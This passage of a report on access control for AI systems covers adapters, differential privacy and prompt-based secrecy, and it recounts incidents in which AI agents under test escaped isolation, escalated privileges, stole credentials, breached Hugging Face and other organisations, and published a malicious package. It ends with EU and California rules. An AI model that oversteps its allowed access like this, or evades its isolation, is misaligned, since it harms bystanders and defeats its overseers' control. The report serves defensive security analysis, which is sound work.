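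This definition covers which weights produce an answer, but not what the answer reveals. If the billing records mention a drug, the billing adapter can repeat the drug's name to a clerk without breaking the rule.

To check that the separation works in practice, an auditor takes a question *q* from domain *A* and asks it twice, first as a user with access to *A* and then as a user with access only to another domain, *B*. If *r* scores each answer from 0 to 1, the *access advantage* is the average difference over many questions and pairs of domains, and it should reach a chosen threshold α:

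average of [*r*(*q*, *A*) − *r*(*q*, *B*)] ≥ α

Jayaraman and colleagues consider a gap of more than 0.2 in exact-answer accuracy sufficient. They also tested whether an auditor could recognise the active adapter's training data. On four of five datasets, the auditor ranked a passage from the active domain above one from another domain at least 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the tests did worse on the fifth dataset, which consisted of medical questions that software had divided into artificial groups.

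These high scores also mean that each adapter retains enough of its own records for a test to identify them. That is acceptable only if everyone in the group may read all of the group's records. Adapters therefore work better when access is granted to whole departments than at the hospital, where clinicians may read only their own patients' letters and every patient would need a separate adapter.

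Users with access to several domains are harder to serve. The table shows the accuracy gaps for users who can access two domains, measured on general-knowledge questions divided into ten subjects.

| Method | What the system does | Accuracy gap | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | Runs both adapters and averages their effects | 0.20 | Answers become very poor beyond two domains |
| Merge | Combines the two adapters into one after training | 0.18 | Answers get worse as more adapters are merged |
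| Union | Trains a new adapter on both sets of data | 0.59 | Each combination needs its own training |

Ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations (2¹⁰ − 1), although Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer. Dividing a small dataset also leaves each adapter with little training data. The separate adapters gave exact answers to only 2% of new questions, while one adapter trained on everything gave exact answers to 17% of the same questions.

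In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) build the separate parts into the model from the start of training. Their modules combine better than adapters do. With all four specialist modules switched on, the model handled virology text as well as an ordinary model 95% of the way through its training. Combined adapters did as well as an ordinary model 78% of the way through.

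With the modules switched off, the model did about as well on the restricted subjects as an ordinary model 54% of the way through training. Models that had never seen the restricted data matched an ordinary model at 53%, so almost all the remaining ability came from general text. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that nobody can cleanly separate restricted knowledge from general ability. The result partly answers this objection, since removing a module worked nearly as well as never training on the data. It also partly supports it, because a model can still infer a good deal from what remains. The method is still experimental. Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its production models.

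### FlexOlmo and withdrawing data

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes how several hospitals, for example, could improve a shared model without giving each other their letters. Each data owner freezes a copy of the same public model and trains a new module beside it on their own computers. The owner then contributes the module but not the data. A component called a router chooses which modules to use for each piece of text. The modules can work together without further joint training because each has been trained to work with the same public model.

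An owner can withdraw by having its module removed, and the rest of the model needs no retraining. When the researchers removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. Other people may still have copies of a withdrawn module, so a hospital would still need a contract about who may hold a copy.

Adding seven modules raised the average test score from 42.4 to 52.4, an increase of about 24%. The paper reports an average improvement of 41%, which doesn't match those scores. The seven datasets only imitated private collections, using material such as news, code and Reddit posts.

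Keeping the data on the owner's own systems doesn't fully protect it, because the shared module may have memorised some of it. Shi and colleagues, who developed FlexOlmo, tried to extract 10,000 mathematics documents and recovered 0.7% of them, compared with 1.6% from the public model after further training on the mathematics data alone, and 0.1% from a model that had not been trained on the documents. At 0.7%, 1,400 letters in a collection of 200,000 would be extractable, although letters may be easier or harder to extract than mathematics. The researchers advise owners of sensitive data to train their modules with differential privacy.

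### What differential privacy promises

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. If *D* is the dataset, *D′* is the same dataset without one letter, and *M* is the training method, then for any set of possible models *R*:

P(*M*(*D*) in *R*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) in *R*) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. To provide this protection, training caps each letter's influence and adds random noise, which makes the model less accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also links stronger privacy to more invented facts. The guarantee is weaker for patients with many letters. With ε = 0.5, one letter can change the odds by a factor of about 1.6, but ten letters can change them by about 148 (*e*⁵). *VaultGemma* (2025), which introduced a Google model trained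 this way from the start, warns that private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. Google's model has only 1 billion weights, but it was the largest openly available model of its kind at release. Differential privacy also treats all users alike, so it can't give a clinician a detail and withhold it from a clerk. Jayaraman and colleagues reject it as a form of access control because it only makes a leak less likely.

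### One question from two people

Suppose patient 3307's cardiologist and a billing clerk both ask a model why the patient stayed two extra nights. The discharge letter lists alcohol withdrawal as the reason. The clerk is allowed to see the dates, the ward and the charges, but not the letter.

| Design | Likely answer to the cardiologist | Likely answer to the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all letters | Alcohol withdrawal, if the model remembers it, or a plausible guess | The same |
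| The same model, with a prompt to keep diagnoses from clerks | The same as above | Usually a refusal, but perhaps the diagnosis if the clerk rephrases the question |
| Lookup under the user's permissions | Alcohol withdrawal, with a link to the letter | The dates and charges, and a note that the available records give no reason |
| Separate clinical and billing adapters | Alcohol withdrawal, if the clinical adapter remembers it | A billing code or a guess |
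| One model trained with differential privacy | Common reasons for a longer stay | The same |

Lookup gives the cardiologist the best answer because the model can read the letter instead of having to remember it. With separate adapters, a cardiologist who has never treated patient 3307 could get the diagnosis too.

The clerk may still find out another way. If the bill lists chlordiazepoxide, a drug often used for alcohol withdrawal, the clerk can ask the model what it is for, and the model can answer from general medical knowledge without any permission check failing. The hospital could prevent this by showing clerks a single charge for medication, unless they need the drug names to do their job.

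### Why a prompt can't keep a secret

A model that has every record cannot be relied on to withhold diagnoses from clerks just because the system prompt tells it to. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) reports that models often use whatever information they have without recognising who may see it. Training them to recognise this helps only somewhat. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), which tested models on database questions from users with different roles, the models with fewer leaks also refused more legitimate requests.

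Jayaraman and colleagues tested the prompt approach by labelling each question with a short instruction, such as "use domain 1", during both training and use. Their auditor could tell the domains apart only 50–59% of the time, barely better than guessing. The label had little effect on the models' answers, though a longer instruction might have worked better.

Rewording the instruction wouldn't fix the underlying weakness because, as with prompt injection, the instruction and the clerk's question both reach the model as text, and the clerk can keep trying new questions. The clerk might ask for a translation of the letter, a story about a similar patient, or a yes or no to each possible diagnosis. The model can't quote the letter, whatever the clerk types, if the letter was never in the training data and the search service doesn't add it to the clerk's prompt.

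## What have break-ins at AI companies shown about access controls?

The search service that looks up patients' letters relies on the login service to identify the clinician. If a thief takes over a clinician's session, every permission check will work as designed but give the thief the clinician's access. In July 2026, three outside researchers showed that a stolen session can lead from a help forum to OpenAI's private code.

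### Hacktron's route into OpenAI's code

The researchers work for Hacktron, a small security company. They published their account, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), in September under the names rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. Discourse hosts OpenAI's forum, which runs on the company's discussion platform. The forum's server used an outdated component for reading images. The component's developers had fixed the faulty code the year before, but the server's version didn't include the fix.

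The researchers used Claude to look for a way to exploit the flaw. An early attempt with Opus 4.8 worked on their own copy of the forum software but not on OpenAI's forum. Anthropic then released Opus 5, and on 25 July the researchers took control of the forum's server.

That should have exposed only the forum, but members signed in with their OpenAI accounts, and a mistake in OpenAI's single sign-on let the researchers go from a member's forum session to that member's ChatGPT and Codex accounts. Codex is OpenAI's programming agent. Some members were OpenAI employees. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that the same sign-on system controls employees' access to sensitive internal systems.

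One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's private code on GitHub. The researchers used that employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to the code, to show that they could, and then stopped. They say they avoided reading anything confidential. Other accounts could have been connected to Slack or email.

A hardware key wouldn't have protected the employee, because the researchers took over a session that began with a genuine login. The forum session should have had narrower permissions, so that ChatGPT would not accept it. The rule that a booking token must not work at the records system is meant to prevent the same mistake. The employee's standing connection to GitHub made things worse, since anyone who took over the Codex account could use that connection too.

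OpenAI learned of the problem from the researchers and confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their first report. It narrowed the permissions of the forum's login tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions, according to 第一财经's *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's review of its GitHub records found only limited reading of private code changes and information about the repositories. People familiar with the repository said it didn't contain model weights. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had temporarily moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, and that they had found and fixed some serious problems.

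OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 but pointed out that its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded tests on the forum. A company may have good reasons to exclude a supplier's servers, but an attacker would ignore the exclusion. The forum belonged in OpenAI's threat model because it shared a sign-on system with ChatGPT, even though the forum held little of value.

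### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face and Modal

Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package server. Many separate workloads shared one credential for this server. The credential also let agents write to the server, and in May they began leaving messages for one another there. In late June, agents combined the credential with a flaw in the server to gain administrator rights.

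A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked the known weak points.

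The tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents began exploiting a different, previously unknown flaw in the package server and reached the internet. The server was still connected to both the agents and the outside world, so a single flaw in it could break the isolation.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test. On 10 July, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the production programs that process datasets. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

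Two access controls could have reduced the damage from the break-in at Hugging Face. The first is credentials that expire quickly, which would probably have been useless by the time an agent found them in a public dataset. The second is limiting programs that open strangers' files to the access they need for that task. At Hugging Face, the programs that processed users' files also had access to credentials that worked elsewhere in the production system.

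The agents also used a rented test environment at Modal, a cloud company. They didn't need a stolen password, because a Modal customer had set up the environment so that anyone on the internet could run code in it. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the company's own platform was not compromised, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In an update on the incident, OpenAI said its models had used four accounts at four services. The models used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

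The break-in at Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and the company announced an attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. Hugging Face's records were good enough to reconstruct about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to the news site The Decoder. That averages about five actions a minute, too fast for a person to review each one before it happens.

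OpenAI now plans tighter network and access rules for all its research, regular automated security tests, better alerts and a central team process for incidents. It also concludes that security controls should be independent of one another, so that if one fails, it doesn't disable the rest.

### Four Anthropic tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs for similar cases. Anthropic found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed these incidents on 30 July. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that the company disclosed a fourth on 9 September.

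In the first three incidents, the models were working in or through a test environment run by Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected and neither company knew, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. In the fourth incident, the model used the same open path as in the third.

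Anthropic says the models in the first three incidents relied on basic access-control weaknesses at the affected organisations, such as poor passwords and services that required no login.

| Model | Weakness at the affected organisation | What the model reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Basic flaws in systems open to the internet | Credentials and several hundred rows of production data |
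| Claude Mythos 5 | A security scanner ran an untrusted package where it could reach credentials | The security company's credentials, then more of its systems |
| Internal research model | A page open to the internet displayed credentials | One company's application |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A file contained a password that gave administrator access | More credentials and one person's private information |

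The second incident also affected bystanders. Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised this too, but carried on. Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That distinction matters for judging the models but not for fixing the open connection, because a network block would have worked whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

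The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible, and it tried to give up eight times. Another misconfiguration prevented it from ending the run, so it continued until it used up its token budget. Operators need to be able to stop an agent without relying on the test software, for example by revoking its credentials or cutting its network connection.

None of the affected organisations alerted Anthropic, and the two it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had a transcript of every run but didn't search them for this problem until OpenAI's disclosure. Its first search missed the fourth incident, which took place in January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further incidents.

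Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of the problem. It has since added real-time monitoring and hardened its test environments, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). Anthropic also promised to check its suppliers more rigorously. Both companies had assumed the machines were offline, and testing the connection before each run would have shown that they were not.

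### Salesloft Drift

An attacker can also reach hundreds of companies by stealing access they have given to a supplier. Drift, a chatbot service owned by the AI company Salesloft, connects to its customers' other services, particularly Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Each customer uses OAuth to delegate some of its access to Drift, which stores the resulting tokens.

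Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user. The attacker later entered Drift's cloud account and took customers' tokens, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts. Google knew of at least 700 victims. They included security companies such as Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which suggests that security expertise was not enough to protect a customer.

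The attacker stole the records without defeating any customer's login or finding a flaw in Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, think the main aim was to find more credentials. The attacker searched the records for passwords and cloud access keys. People often paste these into support requests, so access to support records can lead to access to other systems.

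The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the stolen tokens included refresh tokens. Shorter-lived access tokens alone would therefore have done little, because the thief could keep using the refresh tokens to get new ones. Proof of possession would have helped only if Drift had kept its private keys somewhere the intruder couldn't use them.

Customers could also have set Salesforce to accept Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers. The internet addresses that Larsen and colleagues link to the attack include many from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and this rule would have blocked requests from those addresses. It might not have blocked requests sent from inside Drift's cloud account, which the attacker had already entered.

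Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, and Google warned the public six days later. Google then found that the attacker had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft took Drift offline and replaced the stolen credentials. The attacker deleted some traces of the exports, but the main logs survived, so customers could check what was taken.

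In October 2026, the OpenCode breach exposed another store of many customers' credentials. A customer can't secure such a store, but it can limit what the supplier's credentials give access to. If the hospital connected a chatbot to answer questions about visiting hours, the chatbot would need access to a list of wards and times, but not to patients' messages.

### Which break-ins become public

These incidents are a biased sample. Hacktron's researchers wanted to publish their findings. Anthropic found its cases by searching its transcripts, and a company that never did so would have nothing to disclose. An intruder who copies files with a valid credential may never be noticed. Microsoft's storage link, for instance, was public for almost three years.

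The companies also choose what to reveal. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account. OpenAI has said AI companies lack a clear standard for reporting harmful behaviour by their models during training and testing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two companies' July disclosures don't establish a pattern across the industry.

The sample also leaves out successful defences, because there is usually no incident to report when a hardware key defeats a fake login page. A list of break-ins therefore makes strong login look less useful than it is. The evidence from Google and Microsoft accounts is a much better guide to its value because it includes attacks that failed.

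### The incidents against the controls

In the table, "would stop" means the control, properly set up, would probably have prevented the main break-in. "Would limit" means the intruder would have reached less or had less time. "Failed" means the control was in place but didn't prevent the harm. Supplier access covers what a supplier's systems can reach and whether the customer checks how the supplier has set them up.

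| Incident | Strong login | Short-lived credentials | Narrow permissions | Separated networks | Supplier access | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron at OpenAI | Little effect | Would limit | Would stop | Failed | Would stop | Would limit |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Little effect | Would limit | Would limit | Failed | Little effect | Failed |
| OpenAI models at Modal's customer | Would stop | Little effect | Would limit | Would stop | Little effect | Would limit |
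| Anthropic's four tests | Would limit | Would limit | Would limit | Would stop | Would stop | Failed |
| Salesloft Drift | Unknown | Would limit | Would limit | Would limit | Would limit | Would limit |

Strong login is marked "unknown" for Drift because Salesloft hasn't said how the attacker entered its GitHub account. If the attacker used a stolen password, a passkey might have prevented the whole campaign. In Anthropic's tests, a second factor could have blocked the administrator login in the fourth incident, but it would not have blocked every route in the other incidents.

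Short-lived credentials would not clearly have stopped any of the break-ins. At Hugging Face, they would have made the leaked credentials useless, but an agent might have opened a new account and uploaded files from there.

Narrow permissions would have helped in every case, but excessive ones are easier to identify after an intruder has used them. OpenAI had to find one faulty sign-on setting among a great many before anyone attacked it.

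Network separation failed at OpenAI in two ways. A shared sign-on system connected the forum to ChatGPT, even though the forum was on another company's servers. In the test environment, the package server gave the agents a way across the network boundary. When the hospital checks that its training network is separate, it should therefore look for shared logins and services as well as direct connections.

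Logging failed mainly because of how people handled the logs. OpenAI had an alert 11 days before its agents began the activity that led to Hugging Face, and Anthropic had transcripts for months before it searched them. The hospital should decide in advance which alerts require its agent to stop, and authorize whoever is on duty at night to stop it without first working out why it is misbehaving.

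## Which of these measures do laws and standards require?

Few laws go into detail about logins, permissions or keys for AI systems, so it is mostly up to the hospital whether its night staff can stop its agent. The two most relevant laws are the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The EU also has a code of practice that model developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Most other documents on the subject are voluntary, including the UK's code and the six cyber agencies' advice on agents.

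| Instrument | Who has to follow it | Starting date | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly whoever develops the system, even for its own use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | 2 August 2025 | European Commission, since 2 August 2026 |
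| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Published in July 2025 | The AI Office uses it to assess signatories |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with the most computing power | January 2026 | California's Attorney General |
| NIST's overlays and Cyber AI Profile | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it | Still in preparation | Nobody |
| Australian requirements for agents | Australian government agencies | Already published | The agencies themselves, with no fines in the standard |

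### The EU AI Act

High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education and credit decisions, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Article 15* page states that these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance and, where appropriate, have measures against attacks such as data poisoning. The developer chooses the technical solutions, which must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The article doesn't mention passkeys, permissions or agents' identities.

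A developer may be able to meet part of this duty by complying with the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products. In that case, the risk assessment for that law should also cover AI-specific attacks, according to the European Commission's *Recital 77*.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Without the standards, developers have little guidance beyond the word "appropriate".

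The Omnibus also clarifies that if at least one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before the starting date, the developer can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A system with weak access controls could therefore stay on sale well after 2027.

The Omnibus is much more specific about bias checks. An organisation may use sensitive personal data, such as patients' health or ethnicity, to check whether a system treats some groups worse, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must strictly control and document access, allow only authorised people to see the data, and not share it with other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

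Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as the risk of helping people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, have a separate duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty. It has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

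### What the EU code adds

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes that duty in more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign still has the legal duty and must show another way that it complies.

Each signatory to the code sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do. The two named groups correspond roughly to RAND's SL3, which covers crime groups and insiders. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, an example document from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sets SL3 as a minimum. The code requires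 no particular level and doesn't name states as attackers, though a company with one of the world's best models would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect them.

The appendix, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists the measures. The main ones on identity and access are:

- **Logins:** multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, and restrictions on sharing accounts and devices.
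- **Copies of the weights:** a register of every device and place that stores them, and an alert if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage.
- **Encryption:** at least 256-bit security in storage and transport, with the keys in a security chip, and confidential computing "as appropriate".
- **Permission to use the weights:** explicit approval for each person and program, which the company checks at least every six months.
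- **Insiders:** background checks on people who could read or change the weights, and isolation to stop a model from copying itself out.
- **Assurance:** frequent simulated attacks, tools to detect intruders, and outside security reviews if the company lacks the expertise itself.

Some of these measures are loosely specified. A texted code counts as multi-factor authentication, although an attacker can capture it with a fake login page and relay it to the real site in real time. The code of practice suggests limiting how fast programs with access to the weights can send out data, but gives no rate. It also doesn't list approval by two people, which RAND recommends and Anthropic says it uses for access to weights.

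A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must justify the change in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. The report must also explain how the signatory's defences meet the Security Goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The signatory can't redact this report unless national security law requires redactions, so the AI Office should learn more than the public does.

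The security commitments don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. This exemption makes sense for preventing the spread of dangerous abilities, since a thief could get a better model for free, but it would be a poor rule for the hospital, whose fairly weak model may have memorised patients' letters.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

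SB 53 doesn't set a minimum for those practices, so a company could comply with this part of the law by publishing a modest plan and following it. But the commitments it publishes are enforceable. If a company writes that two people must approve every copy of its weights and then lets one engineer make copies alone, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

Companies may redact details to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Some redaction is reasonable, but it may leave outsiders unable to tell a strong plan from a weak one.

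California's reporting rule has a larger gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). A developer therefore doesn't have to report a theft that hasn't yet caused such harm. If someone used the stolen model to hurt people a year later, investigators would first have to connect the harm to the theft.

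Loss of control of a model also counts only if it causes death or injury. This probably explains why the law didn't cover the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers that gap a mistake. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

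### NIST's drafts and Australia's rules for agents

NIST is preparing "control overlays" for AI, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes as fully specified sets of security controls adapted from a general baseline. The planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. For agents, an overlay could turn a principle such as least privilege into a list of controls that an auditor can check.

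Progress has been slow. NIST aimed to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The latest stage appears to be NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), released in January for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models. The hospital's model writes text and its agent takes actions, so neither fits this first overlay well. Organisations will be able to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like.

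NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, also still seems to be a draft. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* predicts that the Pentagon will consider the profile when it writes a new AI security requirement. That could make the voluntary profile binding, as has happened with earlier NIST standards. The practice guide on agent identity that Booth and colleagues proposed will also be voluntary.

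An addendum to the Australian Government's AI technical standard requires agencies to give each AI agent a unique identity, with its own credentials and access only to the information and tools it needs. Agents must not be able to grant themselves more access. Agencies "should", but don't have to, list the tools each agent requires and keep approvals for high-impact ones. The Australian Government also requires agencies to make a person accountable for what an agent does.

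An agency that gave an agent an employee's password, as the cardiologist did at the hospital, would clearly break the first of these rules. Under the AI Act, a regulator would have a case only if the system was high-risk, and would then have to argue that sharing the password was inappropriate to the risk.

### What the hospital must do

If the hospital is in the EU, its letter-drafting model and booking agent are probably not high-risk. Under the Omnibus, systems meant only for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience do not count as performing a "safety function", which is one of the tests for AI in regulated products. The hospital should still get legal advice on whether its software counts as a medical device, since a missed follow-up can harm a patient. An AI system that sorts emergency patients by urgency would be high-risk.

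| Activity | What the hospital must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Storing and training on letters | Protect them under EU data protection law, which applies alongside the AI Act | Which logins, permissions and encryption are good enough |
| Checking the model for bias with sensitive data | Restrict and document access, keep out other parties, delete the data afterwards | Whether to run the check, if the system isn't high-risk |
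| Drafting letters and booking appointments | Probably nothing specific on security under the AI Act | The agent's identity, its permissions and the program that checks its bookings |
| Sorting emergency patients, if it adds this | Protect the system against tampering and data poisoning from December 2027 | Which defences suit the risk |

The Omnibus's rule on bias checks would bar the hospital from sharing sensitive data it was using for such a check with its outside labelling company. The labellers could still mark follow-ups in masked letters under an ordinary contract that meets data protection law.

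Most of the measures that would protect patients, including hardware keys and short-lived credentials, are in the right-hand column. Data protection law still gives the hospital a strong reason to adopt them, because the hospital may have to explain after a breach why its security was appropriate, and a shared password protecting 200,000 letters would be hard to defend.

### What a frontier laboratory must do

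A laboratory might earn more than $500 million a year, train models above California's threshold, sell them in Europe and have signed the EU code.

| Subject | What the laboratory must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Plan for insiders and for outsiders who don't work for a state | How far to plan for states |
| Logins | Use multi-factor authentication | Whether to require passkeys or hardware keys |
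| People with access to weights | Approve each one, limit their number, check the list every six months | How many is too many |
| Copies of weights | Register and encrypt them | How many to keep, and whether two people approve each new one |
| Outgoing data | Limit it where programs have access to the weights | The rate |
| Publication | Describe its weight security in California and report in full to the AI Office | How much to redact from the public version |

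A laboratory can replace any measure listed in the EU code if it justifies the substitute. It also doesn't need separate frameworks for the EU and the United States. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws on both the EU code and California's SB 53.

The choices in the right-hand column make a large difference. For example, the limit on outgoing data can determine whether stealing a model takes days or years. A laboratory could set a loose limit and still say that it restricts outgoing data, so the AI Office would have to ask what the limit is.

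### Too vague or too fixed?

Critics of flexible rules argue that nobody can enforce them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems in the provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), prefers the approach of the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature had then passed it, to that of California's SB 53. The New York bill required reasonable cybersecurity protections, so the state could act against a company with a poor plan as well as one that broke its own plan. "Reasonable" is vague too, but courts have long experience interpreting it.

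SB 53's penalties are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's daily penalties can add up to more. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office can inspect its premises and fine it up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it defies an order. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that would be up to about $68,000 a day, which would exceed $1 million after 15 days.

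The opposite criticism is that fixed controls go out of date. The EU code recommended attested confidential computing in July 2025, and three months later TEE.fail showed how to fake the attestations. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also become outdated. If better methods keep halving the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months, then in two years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the computing, and the law would not cover the new model.

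California's lawmakers anticipated this problem and required a state department to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but the legislature has to make the changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards. That would be faster, but companies would be less certain what the rules will require when a model they are training now is ready.

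The EU code fixes the objective but lets companies replace the measure used to meet it, which is a sensible compromise. TEE.fail weakened one measure, but the objective of keeping intruders away from weights in use still applies, and a company can meet it in another way. This approach depends on the AI Office having enough technical staff to judge the substitutes.

Fixed rules also last longer when they specify a result an inspector can check. An inspector can compare a register of weight copies with what is on the servers, whatever encryption the company uses. Australia's requirement for a unique identity doesn't depend on a particular signature algorithm, so agencies won't need a new rule when they replace P-256.
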